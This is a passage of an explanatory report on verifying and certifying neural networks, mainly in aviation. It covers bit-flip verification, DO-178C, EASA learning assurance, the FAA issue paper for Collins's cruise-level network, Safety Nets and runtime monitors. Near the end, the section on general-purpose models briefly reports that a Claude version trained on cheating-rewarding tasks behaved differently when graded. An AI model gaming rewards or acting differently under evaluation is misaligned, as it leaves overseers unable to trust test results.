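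*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, which covers many bit flips with one calculation by replacing a weight with a range that includes every value a flip could produce. In the example network, the weight from h1 to y is stored as 127, and a single flip can change it to values between −1 and 126, inclusive. For the input (1, 0.5), the output is then between 0.244 and 1. These bounds may be looser than necessary because the weight range includes many values that no flip can produce, such as 0.25. The verifier can tighten the bounds by dividing the weight range into parts. If that fails, it translates the problem into an exact form for a general-purpose solver.

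Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden units, stored with 4 to 8 bits per weight, and allowed one to four flipped bits. The range method was up to 30 times as fast as checking each flip separately. For most of the networks, they proved that the permitted flips would not change the answer in the given input region. The proofs cover flips in stored weights and biases, but not errors in the processor's calculations.

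### Reusing a proof after the weights change

One update step can invalidate a proof, even when it brings the network closer to the intended rule, as it does in the example network. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step changes the network's output near (1, 0.5) from x1 to 1.2225·x1 + 0.055·x2. For inputs within 0.1 of that point, the output now ranges from about 1.12 to 1.38, so the earlier proof that it is always below 1.15 no longer holds.

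A proof over a range of weights still holds for any new weights inside that range. The range may be wide enough to cover later rounding, but the update step moved one weight by 0.1, ten times as far as the range of 0.01 in the example above. Further training also normally changes every layer, and methods such as ModelStar work best when only one layer has changed.

Some methods reuse part of an earlier proof. Das and colleagues studied templates, which are ranges of hidden-layer outputs that a verifier has already shown to lead to an acceptable result. In the example network, h1 between 0.65 and 0.85 and h2 between 0.3 and 0.7 guarantee an output of at most 1.2. If another set of inputs keeps both units within these ranges, the verifier can stop at the hidden layer. The template remains valid if only the weights before it change, although the verifier must then recalculate the hidden-layer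 ranges that each set of inputs produces. If the weights after it change, the verifier must prove the template again. With the updated output weights of 1.075 and 0.55, the same ranges allow an output of up to about 1.30.

Earlier researchers had used templates successfully for related questions about a single network or its quantised versions. Das and colleagues found that the benefit varies widely even there. A template placed after layer k of L layers can save at most

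share of questions that fit the template × (L − k) / L

of the verifier's work, before the cost of making and searching the templates. If half the questions fit a template after the second of seven layers, the saving is at most 36%. To fit many questions, a template must have wide ranges, but wide ranges leave more units undecided in later layers, and the proof may then fail. The researchers' own method decides where to place templates and when to do without them. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier way of using templates.

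Developers could also try to prove directly that the old and new networks give nearly the same output for every input in a set. Such a proof has to deal with the hidden units of both networks at once. It would also have to leave out the inputs that the correction was meant to change, and developers often cannot say exactly which inputs those are. The standard language for writing specifications could not express properties of two networks until version 2.0, which came out in 2026.

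## What certification bodies accept

Before an aviation authority approves equipment, the developers must provide evidence for each stage of their work, from the requirements to the finished product, in addition to a proof or a test score. Existing rules define that evidence for software written by people. Regulators in Europe and the United States are still working out what evidence to require when training has set the weights.

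### Requirements, code and tests under DO-178C

DO-178C is the main document for approving software in commercial aircraft. The American standards body RTCA publishes it jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. As *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) explains, DO-178C covers everything from planning and requirements to coding and testing, and the work it requires depends on the software's level, from A (most critical) to E.

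| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement, every outcome of every decision, and every condition's own effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set amount |
| E | None | No set amount |

At levels A to C, developers must also trace the code to the requirements it serves. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them and record which lines of code they execute. Suppose a program is meant to double x1, but a programmer has left in a line that outputs zero whenever x1 is above 0.95. If no test uses such a value, the record shows that the line never ran. Someone then has to name the requirement that the line serves or remove the line.

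The code that runs a neural network has no such lines. It is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies ReLU in the same way for every unit, and the network's behaviour depends on the numbers the loop reads. For the input (0.2, 0.6), the example network's h1 is active and h2 is inactive, so this one test runs every statement and takes both outcomes of the decision inside ReLU. That is enough coverage even for level A. The network also passes the test, with the correct output of 0.4, but it misses its tolerance for about 87% of inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1.

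In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer likewise note that a single test case can give 100% coverage of a network. The three are engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace. In an earlier presentation, Cofer (2023) also said that coverage cannot reveal a missing requirement or a shortage of training data. He called the traceability objectives irrelevant to networks, because neither the weights nor the lines of code represent design choices that serve particular requirements.

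Engineers could set a stricter target, such as testing every pattern of active and inactive units. That would work for the example network, where (1, 0.5) produces a different pattern from (0.2, 0.6) and exposes the fault. But a collision-avoidance network with 300 units could have up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

DO-178C is still useful for checking that the aircraft's computer does the multiplications and additions correctly, but there is still no agreement on what evidence should support the weights.

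### Learning assurance

EASA's answer, learning assurance, moves the scrutiny to the data, the training and the trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its objectives in detail.

Developers must set quality requirements for their data, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and show that the data suit the intended operating domain. They must also document every step from raw data to the delivered model, so that an investigator can trace a given set of weights to the data and training run that produced it.

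Training takes place on the ground, and the aircraft carries a frozen model. If the developers convert the model for the aircraft's computer, for instance by rounding its weights, they must show that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour. A later change of processor or software requires a new analysis of which evidence still holds. This is sensible because different hardware can give different outputs from the same weights.

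Developers then have to measure performance on independent data that reflect operating conditions. They also have to quantify how well the model generalises to new inputs, which is harder. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA acknowledges in its guidance that bounds from learning theory are typically too loose for large networks. Applicants therefore combine theory with extensive testing. According to EASA's notice *Artificial Intelligence*, a two-year research project called MLEAP sought practical methods for generalisation guarantees, representative data and robustness.

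The operating domain partly replaces traceability. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's essay on EASA's latest guidance, explains that EASA treats the domain as a "proxy" for it. Developers who cannot trace an output to a requirement can at least show that it arose under conditions the system was meant to handle. This is a weaker assurance, because the network can still be wrong within its domain, as the example network is for the input (1, 0.5) in a domain of 0 to 1.

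At first, EASA will accept only applications in which the network learned offline from labelled examples and the learned part is not level A or B, the levels for parts whose failure would be most serious. The network must meet all the requirements of its assigned level, even if it is a small part of a larger system.

The guidance is not generally binding, but EASA can make it a condition of approval for a particular project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aeroplanes, requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in the first version of the guidance. EASA issued the special condition after companies proposed to put neural networks in their products.

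### The European proposals of 2025 and 2026

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they decide. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. A separate scale, lettered A to E, describes the consequences of a failure.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first formal rule proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act. It moved ideas from the guidance into rulemaking and applied them to all of aviation. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

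The proposal keeps the main restrictions. In statements quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it will initially limit how critical an AI system may be and will not permit learning during operation. Developers may update a model only through a controlled and documented process. Training, validation and test data must be independent of one another.

According to EASA (2026), the concept paper of 3 June 2026 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 systems. Christensen and colleagues report that it also splits the generalisation objective into two parts, one on bounds set in advance and one on the trained model. Under the second part, developers get credit for checking the trained model directly, even when theory gives only a loose bound.

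Another new idea is credit for improving safety. mefby explains that EASA could lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but never where a failure would be among the most catastrophic.

Both documents were still proposals when EASA summarised them for a conference in September 2026. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group quoted by Halldale, wants strict limits. It considers systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track their processing. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks. In *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, argues instead that engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not a network performs it.

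### The Collins cruise-level network

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual products instead of general rules. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours working within existing procedures, beginning with low-criticality functions, and approving only models that no longer learn. When the rules do not cover a question about a product, the FAA and the applicant settle it in a document called an issue paper.

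Collins Aerospace used this process for its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, and the function is level D. Evans reports that Ford told a panel the network offered no new capability. Collins chose it to test the route to certification and worked with the FAA for more than a year.

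Bezzecchi and colleagues list the evidence that Collins described to the FAA:

- The design and intended use of the network, with the operating domain in which it should work.
- The training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training procedure, including tools and settings.
- Test results showing that the trained network meets its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for the advisory function.

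The FAA accepted a method for showing compliance on this basis and recorded it in an approved issue paper. The method applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for equipment. The network was only one component of the software, but the FAA did not relax any requirements for that reason.

The agreement shows that a regulator will accept evidence about data, training and test performance for a learned function. It does not settle the hardest question, because at level D, DO-178C does not require developers to trace code to detailed requirements or to measure coverage. The task was also unusually convenient to test, because the older algorithm can presumably supply a correct answer for any test input. A network that detects runways has no such reference.

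### ED-324 and the first approvals

A joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE has worked since 2019 on a standard that could do for machine learning what DO-178C does for software. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. The committee has repeatedly postponed the standard. EUROCAE once gave a target of 31 December 2025, and Jahn (2025), in *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

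The first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. It describes how to develop the data and the model, and then how to check that the trained model performs as well once it is part of the real system. DO-178C then applies to the software as before.

The FAA objects that the draft focuses too much on the process and too little on the finished network. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the network's precision, expected error and sensitivity to changes in the input, and to show that the deployed system meets them. The experiments with random seeds support this objection. They show that the same procedure can produce networks of very different quality, so evidence that the procedure was sound cannot replace tests of the particular weights.

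Companies and regulators have also been too optimistic about when approvals would come. In *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*, Warwick reported that the Swiss company Daedalean expected certification of PilotEye, which uses a network to recognise objects from the cockpit, by early 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that EASA's first formal approvals were due by the end of that year. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 lists guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved product. The Collins agreement covers the method of showing compliance and does not approve a finished product.

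### Safety Nets

Engineers can also design a system so that its safety depends less on the weights. A Safety Net does this by combining a network with a table of corrections. Christensen and colleagues built two for simplified versions of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. The correct advice already exists as a large table, and the network serves to compress it. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network to reproduce the advice at every point in the table.
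2. Run the trained network on every point and compare the answers.
3. Store each point where the network is wrong, with the correct advice.
4. In flight, round the situation to the nearest point. Use the stored correction if there is one, and the network's answer if there is not.

There is no held-out test set, because the system only ever answers for points in the table. Memorising them is the aim.

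| System | Points | Network correct | Corrections (approximate) | Size of networks | Size of corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal turns | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 7,500 | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| Climbs and descents | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 810,000 | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(A MiB, or mebibyte, is slightly more than a million bytes.) With the corrections, both systems give the right advice at every point, however bad the network is, though a worse network needs a longer list. On a grid with steps of 0.1 between 0 and 1, the example network's list would contain 102 of the 121 points.

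The guarantee does not cover situations between the points. At (0.1, 0.1), the example network outputs 0.1 where the rule gives 0.2. This error is just within the tolerance, so the list contains no correction. The input (0.14, 0.1) rounds to the same point and also gets 0.1, but the rule gives 0.28, so the error of 0.18 is too large. An earlier Safety Net, described by Damour and colleagues in 2021, avoided this gap. They divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes, used verifiers to try to prove the network's advice correct throughout each box, and stored the boxes for which the proof failed.

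Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes of their Safety Nets with the 4 GiB (about 4.3 billion bytes) that a version of ACAS X based only on tables would need. This comparison exaggerates the memory saving, because the systems they tested are much smaller than the real one. The horizontal system, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A plain table with one byte of advice per point would take only about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, in each case less than the corresponding Safety Net. More compact storage could reduce the vertical Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the guarantee than for a saving in memory.

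The method also requires a correct answer for every possible input. Nobody could list those answers for a camera that looks for runways, because even a colour image of only 32 × 32 pixels can take about 10^7,398 different forms.

### Runtime monitors

For tasks without a complete table, engineers can add a monitor, which may check during operation that the network's inputs lie within the operating domain, that its output is plausible, or that another sensor gives a consistent reading. If a check fails, the system alerts the pilot or switches to a simpler method. Engineers can write the monitor and the fallback as conventional software and certify them under DO-178C.

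Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation described this approach to the panel that Evans covered. Only three functions in Joby's autonomous system use machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Hardware and software around the learned parts detect faults and return the aircraft to a safe mode. The UK's Military Aviation Authority similarly recommends fixed models and a defined operating domain, and notes that design choices can make the learned part less critical (MAA, 2025).

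The benefit depends on how many of the network's failures the monitor misses:

rate of undetected failures = network's failure rate × share of failures that the monitor misses

If a network fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, the monitor must miss no more than one failure in 100,000 to bring the rate down to 10⁻⁹ per hour. To show this with 95% confidence under the zero-failure rule, testers would have to see the monitor catch about 300,000 independent failures in a row. That is far easier than flying for billions of hours, but the failures must represent those that will occur in use, including kinds that nobody has thought of. A monitor that checks only the range of the inputs would accept (1, 0.5) and let the example network's wrong answer through.

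Joby's account gives no detection rates. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, assessed this kind of monitoring and recommended both further research on it and new standards for AI.

### Medical devices and road vehicles

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further than aviation authorities in planning for new weights. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a medical device. The plan describes the intended changes, the data and tests the manufacturer will use for each, and the possible effects on safety. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

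Such a plan suits changes like retraining on images from a new scanner. Its value depends on the tests, because a plan that requires only a stable average score would miss new errors in cases the old network got right. Durand would like aviation to have a way to update models without full recertification, but says regulators and industry still have to define it.

For road vehicles, the 2024 specification ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI safety alongside the older standards for malfunctions and for unsafe behaviour without a malfunction. In a passage quoted in slides by the consultancy Critical Systems Labs, the specification rules out detailed requirements that would by themselves make the remaining risk acceptably low. Manufacturers instead build a safety argument for each project. This lets them choose evidence that fits the task, but two cars can comply through quite different arguments, and a reviewer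 has to judge each one.

### General-purpose models

All these approaches rely on a full specification and a bounded operating domain. A general-purpose language model can have neither, because it answers questions on any subject and its users may type anything. EASA's 2026 concept paper does cover language models. According to mefby, developers could use one as a component, under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation. Artificial general intelligence, by contrast, "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified".

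Evaluations and audits provide narrower evidence. In an evaluation, testers give the model a set of tasks, or search for prompts that make it behave badly. A successful attack proves that a fault exists, but a failed search shows only that the testers did not find one with the methods and time they had. A pass rate applies to the tasks in the test and to others from the same source. It can mislead if the model behaves differently when graded, as happened with the version of Claude trained on tasks that rewarded cheating.

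An audit examines the developer's records and procedures. Auditors can check whether the developer ran the tests it reports and fixed the faults it found, and who may approve a release. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, is based on this kind of audit. It covers how the organisation manages AI and does not give a failure rate for any model.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, to reduce the risks they find, and to report serious incidents. These duties fall short of certification as used in aviation, because no specification defines what the model must do for every permitted input.

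Organisations that use such a model can narrow the problem by limiting what they use it for. A hospital that uses one only to sort incoming letters by department can define the permitted inputs, list the acceptable outputs and measure the error rate on its own letters. It can also send uncertain cases to staff. The evidence then supports that use of that version of the model, so the hospital needs to repeat the tests when the supplier changes the weights.
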